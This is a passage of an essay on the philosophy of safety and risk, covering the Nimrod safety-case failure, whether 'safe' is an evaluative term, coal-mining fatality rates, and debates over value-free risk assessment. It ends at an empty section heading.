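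On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The duct and the refuelling system had created this danger decades earlier, and the safety case was meant to find such dangers.

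Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ did not check the safety case properly, and the ministry accepted it.

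A long record without a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and searching for reassurance adds little to it. Suppose an engineer thinks a compartment is 90 per cent likely to be safe and looks for documents that support this. She has a 95 per cent chance of finding them if it is safe and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't, because an old aircraft has plenty of reassuring documents. Finding them should therefore raise her confidence only from 90 to about 90.5 per cent. Suppose she instead looks for ways a fire could start, which might also help her prevent one. If she has an 80 per cent chance of finding a hazard in an unsafe compartment and a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly identifying one in a safe compartment, then finding none should raise her confidence from 90 to about 98 per cent.

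Leveson argued in 2011 that this weakness is built into safety cases, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe, and she noted that no one had carefully compared safety cases with other forms of regulation. Haddon-Cave had proposed renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

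Defenders of safety cases say the Nimrod's was a bad example of a good practice. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve what someone has already decided. In their view, engineers should base a safety case on a search for hazards, start it when development starts, and continue it until the system goes out of service. Engineers can then change the design if the argument fails, which is difficult when the aircraft is already 30 years old. Under the main alternative, a list of fixed rules, an operator can follow every rule and still miss a danger that the rule-makers did not foresee. Outsiders can also challenge specific claims in a written argument. Anyone who read the Nimrod's case closely could have seen how many hazards were still open.

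That defence works only if someone reads it. The British government complains that nuclear safety cases are "excessively detailed" and wants operators to write concise ones themselves instead of paying consultants to satisfy regulators. Haddon-Cave had recommended much the same for military aircraft. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the nuclear regulator has already published new guidance asking for clearer and more proportionate arguments. Shorter cases should be easier to challenge, provided operators do not leave out unresolved hazards.

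## Whether "safe" is a descriptive or an evaluative word

The standard claim of a safety case is that a system is "acceptably safe". "Acceptably" expresses a value judgement, but it is less clear whether "safe" does too or only describes the system, as "heavy" or "watertight" would. If "safe" is purely descriptive, an assessor needs values to apply it only because her evidence is incomplete, but if it is also evaluative, she would need them even if she knew everything about the system.

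There are three main accounts of what "safe" means. On the first, safety is a physical fact about a thing. On the second, calling something safe means estimating its risk and then, separately, judging that risk acceptable. On the third, nobody can fully separate the description from the judgement.

### A physical fact

The *Final Report Summary* of a philosophy project about risk, published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, expresses the view that "safe" is a descriptive word as "either the bridge is safe to pass or it is not". This view explains how everyone can be wrong about safety. The people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft thought for decades that it was safe, though its fuel system was next to a very hot duct the whole time.

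It is hard to say which physical fact safety is. It has to concern the chance of harm rather than whether harm occurs, and that chance is almost never zero. The 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster all came back, but few people would now call them safe. Similarly, a drunk driver may arrive home safely without having driven safely.

In a 2006 article, the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguish absolute safety, meaning no risk, from relative safety, meaning risk below some level. Nothing is safe in the absolute sense, though some writers on aviation define safety as the absence of harm. The lead opinion in a 1980 US Supreme Court case about benzene, an industrial chemical, held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk. It suggested that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, while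 a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. Somebody has to decide where to draw the line between these two figures, because chemistry alone can't determine it.

### An estimate and a verdict

William Lowrance, a writer on science policy, gave the best-known version of the second account in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976): "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Scientists measure the risk, and then people judge whether to accept it. The philosopher Sabine Roeser (2007) separates the two tasks in a similar way. She accepts that intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk, but argues that it may be legitimate, and even unavoidable, in judging whether the risk is morally acceptable.

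Lowrance's definition fits drug regulation well. Regulators approve a cancer drug that damages the heart if it saves enough lives, but they would reject a headache pill that did the same damage. The definition fits other cases badly. A firefighter who enters a burning house to rescue a child takes an acceptable risk, but the house isn't safe. Conversely, suppose a baker secretly adds a useless dye to bread that has a one in a billion chance of killing each customer. Many people would find it unacceptable to impose even that risk for nothing, though the bread is safe by any ordinary standard.

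A supporter of Lowrance can repair the definition by saying that a thing is safe if its risk is low enough by the standard for things of that kind. Calling something safe would still involve estimating its risk and then judging whether that risk is low enough. The objection that values already affect the estimate is harder to answer.

The word "risk" expresses a value judgement. Hansson (2005) observes that a tourist speaks of the "risk" of rain when a farmer in a drought would speak of the "chance" of it. This is only a minor objection to Lowrance's distinction between measuring risk and judging safety, because a forecaster can tell both the tourist and the farmer how likely rain is. Comparing harms is a more serious problem. A death is worse than a broken leg, but no measurement shows how many broken legs are as bad as a death. It is also unclear whether a treatment that kills a patient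 of 95 does as much harm as one that kills a patient of 25. An analyst who counts deaths treats the two as equal, while one who counts lost years of healthy life treats the younger patient's death as worse.

### Coal mining from 1950 to 1970

Even if analysts consider only deaths, they have to decide what to divide them by. The risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson illustrated this in 1982 with American coal mines. The numbers of miners and deaths below come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the official record of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration. The tonnages are rounded figures from the US Energy Information Administration, and the rates are calculated from these numbers.

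| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Coal mined (million short tons) | 560 | 613 | +9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Deaths per ton of coal fell while deaths per miner rose because machines were replacing men. Deaths per ton fell to about 0.37 of their earlier level, but each miner produced about 3.66 times as much coal, so deaths per miner rose to about 1.35 times their earlier level (0.37 × 3.66).

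The rise in deaths per miner is smaller than it looks in the table, because one large explosion can change a year's figure. The three-year average around each date rose only from 1.43 to 1.53 deaths per 1,000 miners, and the five-year average hardly changed (1.54 and 1.55). Comparing 1951 with 1971 even shows a fall, from 1.78 to 1.27. Overall, far fewer miners died per ton of coal produced, but being a miner remained about as dangerous as before.

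Deaths in coal mining can be correctly measured per ton or per miner. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to look at deaths per ton, while a man deciding whether to go down the mine, or a union negotiating for him, has more reason to look at deaths per miner.

Lowrance could rightly answer that both rates are facts and that an analyst can and should report both. But anyone who then says that mines became safer, without saying for whom or by which rate, has decided whose interests "safer" should reflect. They have also decided which deaths count, since these figures cover accidents and leave out black lung, the disease miners get from breathing coal dust.

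### Uncertainty as a third ingredient

Risk analysts often treat safety as the opposite of risk, so that it depends only on the severity and probability of harm. Möller, Hansson and Peterson add a third factor, epistemic uncertainty, which is how little people know about the first two. Möller had already objected in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that the usual definition ignores gaps in knowledge. His thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) argues that some common engineering principles make sense only if engineers are trying to reduce uncertainty as well as risk. For example, engineers prefer a fireproof material to a flammable one that must be kept cool, partly because they then don't need to know everything that might heat it up.

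A hard case for this analysis is a pair of devices with the same estimated failure rate. Suppose a hospital can buy either of two pumps that deliver drugs to patients. The old pump has run for millions of uses and fails dangerously once in 10,000. The new one is barely known. Its engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would make it fail once in 1,000 uses, and a 90 per cent chance that it never fails. Its estimated failure rate is therefore

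0.10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

A patient who will use a pump once faces the same chance of failure with the old pump as with the new one, so she seems to have no reason to think the new one less safe. But over the hospital's 100,000 uses, the old pump will fail about 10 times. The new pump will probably not fail at all, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it will fail about 100 times. The expected number of failures is 10 in both cases, so whether the new pump is less safe for the hospital depends on whether a small chance of about 100 failures is worse than a near-certainty of about 10, which the failure rates do not determine.

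The hospital could also test the new pump. If it has the fault, 3,000 trial runs would produce at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. If there are no failures, the chance that the pump has the fault drops from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and its estimated failure rate falls to about one in 180,000. The new pump would then look much safer than the old one. In this case, uncertainty is mainly a reason to find out more before buying.

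Möller and his colleagues could fairly reply that engineers rarely have good grounds for a figure like 10 per cent. If any figure from 1 to 50 per cent is defensible, the estimated rate could be anything from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, so it is misleading to say that the two pumps have the same rate. New devices also tend to have faults that nobody has thought of, which an estimate based on known faults leaves out. Both points are good reasons to distrust the new pump's estimate, and therefore to be wary of the pump, but they do not show that a patient would be worse off with it if the estimate were right.

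The three philosophers also distinguish subjective from objective safety. A thing is subjectively safe if someone believes it is safe, and objectively safe if it is safe regardless of what anyone believes. Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. He instead proposes an "intersubjective" concept, based on the best knowledge available to everyone rather than on one person's beliefs.

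This conclusion seems too strong. A mountain has a height even though every measurement of it is also an estimate. And if safety depended on the best available knowledge, asbestos might have been safe until doctors discovered that it caused disease. Möller could use his third ingredient to answer that early users knew too little about asbestos for it to count as safe. Still, it would be simpler to say that asbestos was always dangerous and that people once lacked the evidence to know it.

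### Thick concepts

Values seem to affect how analysts compare harms, which rate they choose and how they treat uncertainty. In the thesis *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), Möller argues that this is to be expected because risk and safety are among the concepts that both describe and evaluate.

Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates. Cruelty is a standard example, because calling a remark cruel condemns it and also gives some idea of what was wrong with it. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, because they condemn a remark without giving much idea of what it was like. John McDowell and Bernard Williams made thick concepts a central topic in moral philosophy in the 1970s and 1980s.

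Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare had earlier thought that a word like "cruel" can be split into a description, something like "deliberately causes suffering", and an expression of disapproval. On their view, the description alone determines which acts are cruel. Body mass index works this way. Doctors consider an index well above 25 unhealthy, but anyone can calculate it from a person's height and weight without caring about health. People can also apply evaluative words without sharing the evaluation, which supports the split. For example, an atheist can usually tell which jokes a believer will find blasphemous.

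McDowell and others reply that nobody has managed to write down the descriptive part of "cruel". "Deliberately causes suffering" would cover a dentist who drills a tooth without anaesthetic because she has none. Adding "unnecessary" excludes her, but deciding what is necessary involves another value judgement. The description also leaves out some cruelty, such as hiding a dying woman's letters from her son so that he never learns she asked for him. Someone who had only memorised a list of cruel acts would not know whether to add this one. She would have to understand what people object to in cruelty, even if she didn't object to it herself. Similarly, an atheist can recognise blasphemy only because he understands what believers hold sacred.

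Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that the acts a moral word covers must themselves share some pattern. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones, which would be surprising if the examples had nothing in common but people's disapproval. If there is such a pattern, someone might learn it without grasping its point, although nobody can yet say what the pattern is. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka took a middle position in 2009, arguing that a thick concept splits into a description and a thin evaluation, but that the description is incomplete, so people need the evaluation to work out exactly which things the word covers.

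The word "safe" gives some support to each side. An inspector who does not care whether anyone dies can check whether an aircraft meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or whether a reactor site passes the population test. Once other people have chosen which harm to measure and what limit to set, he can work from the description alone, as Hare would expect.

But suppose the inspector reviews sleeping pills, and his list of harms contains death, organ damage and falls. A new pill causes none of these, but after a month people cannot sleep without it. He cannot tell from his list whether the pill is safe. A colleague who understands that the list is meant to protect patients from what is bad for them can at least argue about whether dependence belongs on it. This is the kind of new case that McDowell had in mind, and new technologies produce many. People disagree in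 much the same way about which harms "AI safety" covers.

*Thick Concepts in Practice* lists three evaluative aspects of safety that Möller thinks cannot be reduced to a natural measure: uncertainty, the distribution of harm, and the border between harms that count and those that do not.

Steel cables along a road illustrate the problem of distribution. They stop cars from leaving the road, but may injure motorcyclists who hit them. Suppose they reduce deaths among drivers from 20 a year to 10 and raise deaths among motorcyclists from 1 to 3. The total falls from 21 to 13, while the danger to each motorcyclist triples. Möller thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the road has become safer. Lowrance's account can still deal with this case, because an analyst can say that the road is safer for drivers and more dangerous for motorcyclists, and leave others to decide whether the trade-off is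 fair.

Deciding which deaths count as a matter of safety is difficult for Lowrance, who puts the estimate of risk before the value judgement. Suppose that driving between two cities kills more people than flying, but only because some drivers crash on purpose to kill themselves. Few people would say that this makes driving less safe. Yet an engineer who puts a net under a high bridge to prevent suicides would call it a safety measure. Which deaths to include depends on what the count is for, and analysts have to decide this before they can estimate anything, so here the value judgement has to come first.

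Elstein and Hurka's position seems to fit "safe" best. People can separate the description from the evaluation once they have agreed on which harms count, whom to protect and how much risk to allow, but they can't work out what to agree on from a description alone.

### Mixed claims

Scientific findings that use thick concepts are mixed claims, the term Lewens borrowed from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova for empirical claims with a value judgement built into a definition. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova discusses the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists understand well-being in three main ways: as a balance of good feelings over bad ones, as satisfaction with one's life, or as functioning well, with competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. Choosing among these requires a value judgement.

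This differs from inductive risk. The claim that a drug causes heart attacks is purely factual, and on Rudner's argument values affect only how much evidence people should require before accepting it. If scientists knew everything about the drug, they could not be mistaken, so values would no longer affect whether they should accept the claim. In a mixed claim, the value is part of what the claim means. Suppose psychologists knew every commuter's moods and opinions, and found that a long journey makes people gloomier but no less satisfied with their lives. They would still disagree about whether it lowers well-being. Alexandrova notes that mixed claims would remain value-laden even if scientists removed every moral consideration from their standards of evidence.

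The claim that American coal mines became safer between 1950 and 1970 is both descriptive and evaluative. Historians may disagree about whether to count a few of the deaths, but more accurate records would not settle whether to divide the total by tons of coal mined or by the number of miners.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested in 1961 how social scientists could keep their own values out of such claims. An analyst who adapted his proposal to mining would say only that the mines became safer if safety means few deaths per ton, but not if it means few deaths per miner. She could say both without preferring either definition.

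Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definitions to study, and that scientists often know things that bear on the choice. Developmental psychologists, for instance, think attachment matters to a child's well-being partly because they have seen what growing up in institutions does to orphans. Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science: assessing the case for mixed claims*, answers that whoever makes the choice can consult the psychologists. He adds that scientists can pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which is an epistemic reason. He also doubts that mixed claims are a special case, because choosing a definition of well-being directs attention to one phenomenon over another, and philosophers already knew that values influence what scientists study.

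Nagel's method is easy to apply to safety, and useful. The coal table is in effect a set of conditional statements, and it is more informative than an argument about whether the mines "really" became safer. But a licence can't be conditional in the same way. An official has to decide whether a mine may open, so she or someone else has to choose a measure. It is a separate question whether the people who choose the measure should be different from those who do the counting.

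Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science and proposes three rules for using them. Scientists should uncover the values in their measures, check whether the claim holds whichever side of a dispute about values is right, and consult the people concerned. The claim about mining from 1950 to 1970 fails the second test, but the claim that mining became safer between 1970 and 2025 passes it. MSHA recorded 8 deaths among 62,246 miners in 2025, or 0.13 per 1,000, 93 per cent below the 1970 rate. (Since 1973 the count of miners has included office workers, but they could not account for a fall of this size.) Deaths per ton also fell steeply, because output shrank far less than the number of deaths, so a planner and a union leader can agree that mining became safer even if they disagree about what safety means.

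### Whether safety becomes a matter of opinion

If safety involves values, a manufacturer might say that his product is safe in his opinion and that nobody can prove him wrong. Some researchers do describe risk as subjective. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, for example, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1999) argues that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed".

People constructed the concept of risk, as they did every other concept, but rocks killed climbers long before anyone had a word for risk. Even things that would not exist without human customs can be matters of fact. There would be no money if people stopped treating coins and notes as money, but a man who thinks he has £20 in his wallet may be mistaken. Slovic is right that politics and psychology influence risk assessments. This shows that the assessments may be biased, but they can be biased only if there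 is a fact they can get wrong.

People can be wrong about safety. In the survey of attitudes to chemicals by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, many members of the public treated exposure as all or nothing, regardless of dose. Since the harm from most chemicals depends heavily on the dose, this is a factual mistake whatever one values. A manufacturer also makes a factual mistake if his product kills more people than he claims. If he admits the deaths but says that they don't count, he is making a moral claim and owes people reasons for it.

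A concept can be evaluative without every view about it being equally good. According to CORDIS, Möller concludes that the evaluative aspects of risk do not threaten its objective ones. He points out that many moral philosophers think there are right and wrong answers about cruelty or justice. Others disagree, but safety assessors can make progress without settling that dispute. *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a blog post about Alexandrova's work, argues that this science's legitimacy depends less on finding the true theory of well-being than on making its value judgements openly, with the people they affect.

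Many of these value judgements are hardly controversial, such as that a death is worse than a bruise, or that one pump is safer than another if it fails less often, does less damage when it fails and is better understood. Disagreement begins when one pump is better in some of these respects and worse in others, or when the people who benefit are not the ones in danger. There may be no further fact about whether the coal mines became safer between 1950 and 1970, but the records still rule out some opinions, such as the view that more people died per ton of coal in 1970 than in 1950.

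## Whether facts and values can be separated by dividing the work

A safety verdict needs an estimate of harm and a view of how much harm to accept. Scientists could estimate the risk, and officials who answer to the public could decide what to do about it. Governments have organised much of their safety assessment this way since the 1980s, while philosophers have argued about whether the two tasks are really separate.

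### The Red Book and its default assumptions

The best-known version of the scheme comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council wrote it for US agencies that made decisions about cancer-causing chemicals. Its covering letter, quoted by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described these agencies as "hard pressed to clearly and convincingly present the scientific basis" of their decisions.

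The committee defined risk assessment as using facts to estimate how a hazard affects people's health, and risk management as weighing policy options and choosing among them. Suppose a solvent has leaked into a town's well. Toxicologists find out whether the solvent can cause cancer, and then how the number of tumours depends on the dose. Others measure how much of it the residents drink, and the assessors combine these results into an estimate of the risk. ITRC, a coalition led by US state regulators, lists the same four steps in its guidance. Officials then decide whether to filter the water, considering the cost, the law and what residents want.

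The Red Book recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors need to know what decision their work is for. People sometimes misremember it as calling for scientists and officials to be kept apart.

The committee also recognised that science alone could not complete an assessment. It identified about 50 points in a typical cancer assessment where the evidence is insufficient and the assessor has to choose between several plausible assumptions. It called these choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the economic and social policy of risk management, and recommended that agencies make them in advance. The National Academies' chapter *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* defines an inference guideline as "an explicit statement of a predetermined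 choice" among the options. Under such a guideline, an agency chooses once instead of separately for each chemical. Regulators now usually call these choices default assumptions.

One default is the rule for converting a rat's dose into a person's. A 70 kg person weighs about 200 times as much as a 350 g rat. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to assume that the same dose per kilogram had the same effect on both. The EPA scaled doses by body surface instead, which implies that a person is about 5.8 times as sensitive per kilogram as a rat (the cube root of 200). The EPA would therefore have calculated a risk to people about 5.8 times as high as the FDA's from the same rat tumours. In 1992 the agencies proposed a common rule, which gives a factor of about 3.8. There were biological arguments for each rule, but the agencies had to choose before any experiment had settled the matter.

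EPA lawyers had already discovered that assumptions like these are not simply facts when a hearing officer refused their request to accept a set of principles about cancer without further proof. The agency instead put general principles of this kind into its guidelines.

A default also determines who bears the burden of proof. If an agency assumes that risk falls in a straight line with dose unless somebody demonstrates a threshold, the manufacturer has to pay for the research that might demonstrate one. In 1994 members of another council committee disagreed about how cautious defaults should be. Adam Finkel wanted plausible assumptions that were unlikely to understate the risk, while Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted the assumptions that current science best supported. The committee printed both views as appendices.

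William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA in 1983, nevertheless insisted that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only" (quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment*, 1991). He feared that the public would otherwise lose confidence in it. His fear was reasonable, but an assessment that includes 50 policy choices cannot meet his standard. By 1984 he was comparing risk data to a captured spy, who will tell you anything if you torture him long enough.

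### What the later reports changed

In 1996 the council published *Understanding Risk*, which objected to having scientists finish an assessment and then hand it over. It recommended that scientists, officials and affected people alternate between analysis and discussion from the start, so that public concerns could influence which harms the scientists studied. But as Douglas has pointed out, it did not discuss who should judge whether the evidence is sufficient, which was Rudner's question.

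The same approach could extend to that question. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) refers to a case in which Douglas thinks it did. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, oil companies and a council of local citizens used rival experts to argue about tanker safety. They later jointly sponsored and supervised a single study. Because both sides had discussed the assumptions beforehand, neither could easily dismiss the result. This took much time and goodwill, and an agency with thousands of chemicals to assess could not do it for each one.

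*Science and Decisions* (National Academy of Sciences, 2009) kept the distinction between assessment and management but changed the order of work. Some assessments had dragged on for more than a decade while scientists refined estimates that nobody had tied to a decision. The report recommended that officials first list the options, such as filtering the water, closing the well or doing nothing, and that scientists then estimate what each would achieve. It also asked the EPA to state what evidence would justify departing from a default, and to replace unwritten defaults. For example, agencies often leave a chemical out of the calculation when they have no data on it, which amounts to assuming that it is harmless.

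Starting with the options involves officials more in the assessment, but also scientists more in policy. A speaker at the AAP 2026 Conference (2026), a meeting of philosophers in Australia, argued that scientific advisers inevitably help decide which actions and outcomes are worth considering. For example, the council will not vote on buying water from the neighbouring town if the engineers never mention that option.

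### Betz's hedged and conditional findings

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid making value judgements by changing what they report. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives political reasons for wanting this, arguing that elected institutions, not a few experts, should set a democracy's goals, and that people cannot run their own lives if the findings they rely on are shaped by someone else's moral views. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, finds an earlier argument of this kind in the work of W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights leader.

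Betz accepts that scientists would have to decide which errors to risk if they had to declare, under uncertainty, whether a chemical is carcinogenic. But he denies that they have to make such plain declarations. They can hedge a finding enough to put it beyond reasonable doubt, or make it conditional on an assumption they do not endorse. Reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey proposed, is one way to hedge. Betz adds others for cases where nobody can justify a probability.

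The leaking solvent shows how this works. Suppose 10 of 50 rats that received 20 milligrams per kilogram a day developed liver tumours, and none of the controls did. Residents drink 0.002 milligrams per kilogram a day. A straight line down to zero gives a lifetime risk of

(0.20 / 20) × 0.002 = 0.00002

or 20 in a million. If the solvent has a threshold above the residents' dose, the risk is zero. A scientist could report this in several ways:

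| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Plain | The solvent in the town's water causes cancer. |
| Hedged | On present evidence, the solvent may cause no cancer at this dose, or it may cause up to 20 cancers per million people over a lifetime. |
| Conditional on a factual assumption | If risk falls in a straight line with dose and people respond as rats do, the solvent will cause about 20 cancers per million people. |
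| Conditional on a value | If the town will not accept even a possible lifetime risk above one in a million, it should filter the water. |

The scientist who writes the last statement does not say whether one in a million is the right limit, so residents who would accept a greater risk can ignore her recommendation without disputing her science. Betz points out that Douglas herself favours findings that are conditional on values.

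Betz argues that scientists should hedge a finding until it is as secure as facts that policymakers already take for granted, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. These could in theory be false, but nobody allows for that when making a decision. He takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the highest, scientists can give a full probability distribution, and at the lowest they may be able to report only that they understand a process poorly. If experts cannot agree on a range, Betz would have them give an order of magnitude instead.

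### Whether hedged findings are useful

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, doubt that scientists know much about vaccines, climate or child development that is as certain as "coal burns". They suggest that scientists might have to predict a change of between –5°C and 15°C over the next century to be that certain about global temperature, a range too wide to help anyone.

The hedged statement about the solvent has the same problem, because its upper figure of 20 in a million is not beyond reasonable doubt. If people are 3.8 times as sensitive as rats, the figure rises to about 75. Ten tumours in 50 rats is also compatible with a true rate of about 34 per cent, and allowing for this too raises the figure to about 130. Some residents may be more sensitive than others. Daniel Steel has made the general point that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible.

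But a wide range can still be useful. If the law required filtering only when the risk exceeded 1,000 in a million, a range from 0 to 130 would show that filtering wasn't required. If the legal limit were one in a million, it would fall within the range, and the town would learn only that the scientists did not know whether the risk exceeded it. Betz would answer that this is valuable information, since the town can still decide to plan for the worst case. A single town can do that, but a national regulator can't do it for every chemical, because almost any poorly studied chemical has an alarming worst case.

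Ward and Creel report Hicks's objection that deciding which doubts are "reasonable" is itself a value judgement. This is true, but it makes no practical difference when a finding is nearly certain, as with the rat's weight. The objection is stronger when scientists have hedged a finding only as far as they can while keeping it useful, and some doubt remains.

### Reporting scales and small choices

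Scientists who want to hedge may still have to express their beliefs in a form that somebody else has chosen. In the IPCC's vocabulary, for instance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "more likely than not" means one above 50 per cent. The philosopher Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that having to use such a form makes the consequences of error relevant again.

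Suppose the toxicologists agree that there is a 60 to 75 per cent chance that the solvent causes cancer in people. "Likely" might overstate this. "More likely than not" is correct, but a reader may take it to mean 51 per cent. If the town council has said it will filter the water only if cancer is "likely", the toxicologists' choice of word will decide whether the water is filtered. They can hardly choose well without considering what happens if they choose wrongly.

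The toxicologists could avoid most of this difficulty by printing "60 to 75 per cent" next to the word. Steele's argument is strongest where advisers have to use a fixed set of categories, such as IARC's classes of carcinogen, and where laws or markets respond to the category. A finer scale reduces the problem because rounding changes the message less, but it does not remove the problem, since 60 and 75 are also rounded versions of what the toxicologists believe.

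A more difficult objection is that some choices never reach the summary. Ward and Creel cite Rune Nyrup's argument that values influence so many small scientific decisions that scientists do not notice many of them. An analyst may decide how to treat a missing measurement or which outlier to drop. Twenty such choices, with two options each, allow more than a million possible versions of the assessment, too many for anyone to list.

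Betz's usual reply would be to vary the assumptions and report how the result changes. This works well for a few large choices, but it can miss small ones. Suppose each of ten choices raises the estimated risk by 20 per cent. None looks important alone, yet together they multiply the estimate by about 6.2 (1.2 to the power of 10). If each choice were as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it by the same factor, they would partly cancel, typically leaving a net factor of about 1.8. Small choices therefore distort the estimate most when they all push it in the same direction, as one would expect if the analyst, her employer or her whole field had a preference. One remedy is to have separate teams with different leanings analyse the same data, which avoids the need to list every choice. If their results agree, the choices probably did not matter much.

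### MacGillivray's case for formal decision analysis

Risk analysts have also defended value-neutral assessment. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, accepts that values influence which risks people study, what options they consider and how they judge the outcomes, but he wants to keep values out of the analysis and interpretation of evidence.

MacGillivray thinks critics of the value-free ideal wrongly picture regulation as a scientist deciding whether a chemical is safe. That picture fit the Delaney Clause, an American law that treated any food additive found to cause cancer in animals as unsafe. The clause became hard to sustain as chemists detected more carcinogens in food, some far stronger than others. Regulators now mostly ask how large a risk is and what they could do about it.

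MacGillivray also argues that the harm an error does depends on the action people take. If scientists overestimate the risk of a flood, the mistake does little harm if officials only improve the evacuation plan, but a lot if they resettle a village. A scientist who adjusted her estimate to account for this harm would need a different estimate for each option, and she could not foresee everyone who might reuse her work. He would have her give one unadjusted estimate and leave the values to a formal decision analysis.

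In the solvent example, suppose the town has 50,000 residents and a filter would cost $3 million over their lifetimes. On the straight-line model, the filter would prevent 50,000 × 0.00002 = 1 cancer. If there is a threshold, it would prevent none. Scientists estimate the probability that the straight-line model is right, and the town decides how much it would pay to prevent a cancer. If the town would pay $10 million, it should buy the filter if the probability is above 30 per cent. If it would pay $5 million, it should buy the filter only if the probability is above 60 per cent.

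The scientists may be unsure of the probability itself, and Douglas has argued that this brings back the need for value judgements. MacGillivray replies that the probability can take this uncertainty into account. If the scientists think that 20 and 60 per cent are equally good figures for the straight-line model, they can use 40. They should also report how much new data might change the figure, because a town that knew this might pay for another study before buying the filter.

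Hicks and colleagues concede that some philosophers have oversimplified regulation, but they argue that analysts using formal methods still have to make choices that the methods don't determine. MacGillivray wants assessments to be both informative and reliable, and these aims conflict, because a scientist who hedges more will make fewer mistakes but tell people less. In the town's analysis, somebody decided to consider two models. A scientist could add a third, in which low doses are more harmful than the straight line implies, and would then have to give it a weight. Somebody also has to decide when to stop adding models. MacGillivray admits that analysts can rarely describe every source of uncertainty formally, and that simple precautionary rules may be better when uncertainty is very deep.

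They also disagree about what democracy requires. MacGillivray asks what authority scientists have to judge which social outcomes are better. Hicks and colleagues answer that scientists can use the public's values instead of their own, for example by following the mandate that a legislature gave their agency. They compare this to obtaining informed consent from people in experiments. Obtaining consent was also difficult, but research institutions responded with training, rules and review boards instead of abandoning the principle.

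The two sides are closer on default assumptions than they seem. MacGillivray suggests that if anyone should weigh the consequences of scientific error, it is the institutions that write the defaults, because they have more time, expertise and authority than a single analyst. Hicks and colleagues want those institutions to consider these consequences when they write the defaults. The two sides still disagree about how much an analyst has to decide once she has the defaults. That probably varies a good deal between a routine assessment of a pesticide and the first assessment of a new technology.

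### Fixed standards for a mixed audience

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, criticises Betz but defends something close to the value-free ideal. He thinks many public statements need no hedging. A jury that finds a defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt, for example, does not hedge its verdict. In his view, scientists who address the public should keep to a fixed, high standard of evidence, whatever the likely consequences of error in a particular case.

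His reason is that readers need different levels of certainty before they act. Suppose one reader will act on a claim that is 60 per cent probable, another wants 90 per cent and a third wants 99. If scientists change their standard to suit each case, a reader who does not know which values they used cannot tell whether a claim is probable enough for her. If they announce only claims that are at least 99 per cent probable, all three readers can rely on them.

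But a high standard can leave real dangers unreported. If an agency thinks each of 100 chemicals is 95 per cent likely to be harmful and stays silent about all of them, it avoids about 5 false alarms but fails to warn people about roughly 95 real dangers. This policy most harms readers who would have acted on a 60 per cent chance of harm. John's rule therefore works best when people don't take silence to mean "safe" and when the agency can publish weaker evidence another way, as IARC does with its category for possible carcinogens.

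The rule also needs a moral justification, since the argument for it is that it treats a varied public fairly. John sees a possible two-level structure, in which moral reasons justify the fixed standard but scientists do not consult them case by case. Criminal courts work similarly. Societies require strong proof of guilt partly because they think it is terrible to punish the innocent, but a juror should not lower the standard because a particular defendant frightens her.

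### In principle, in practice and as an imperfect rule

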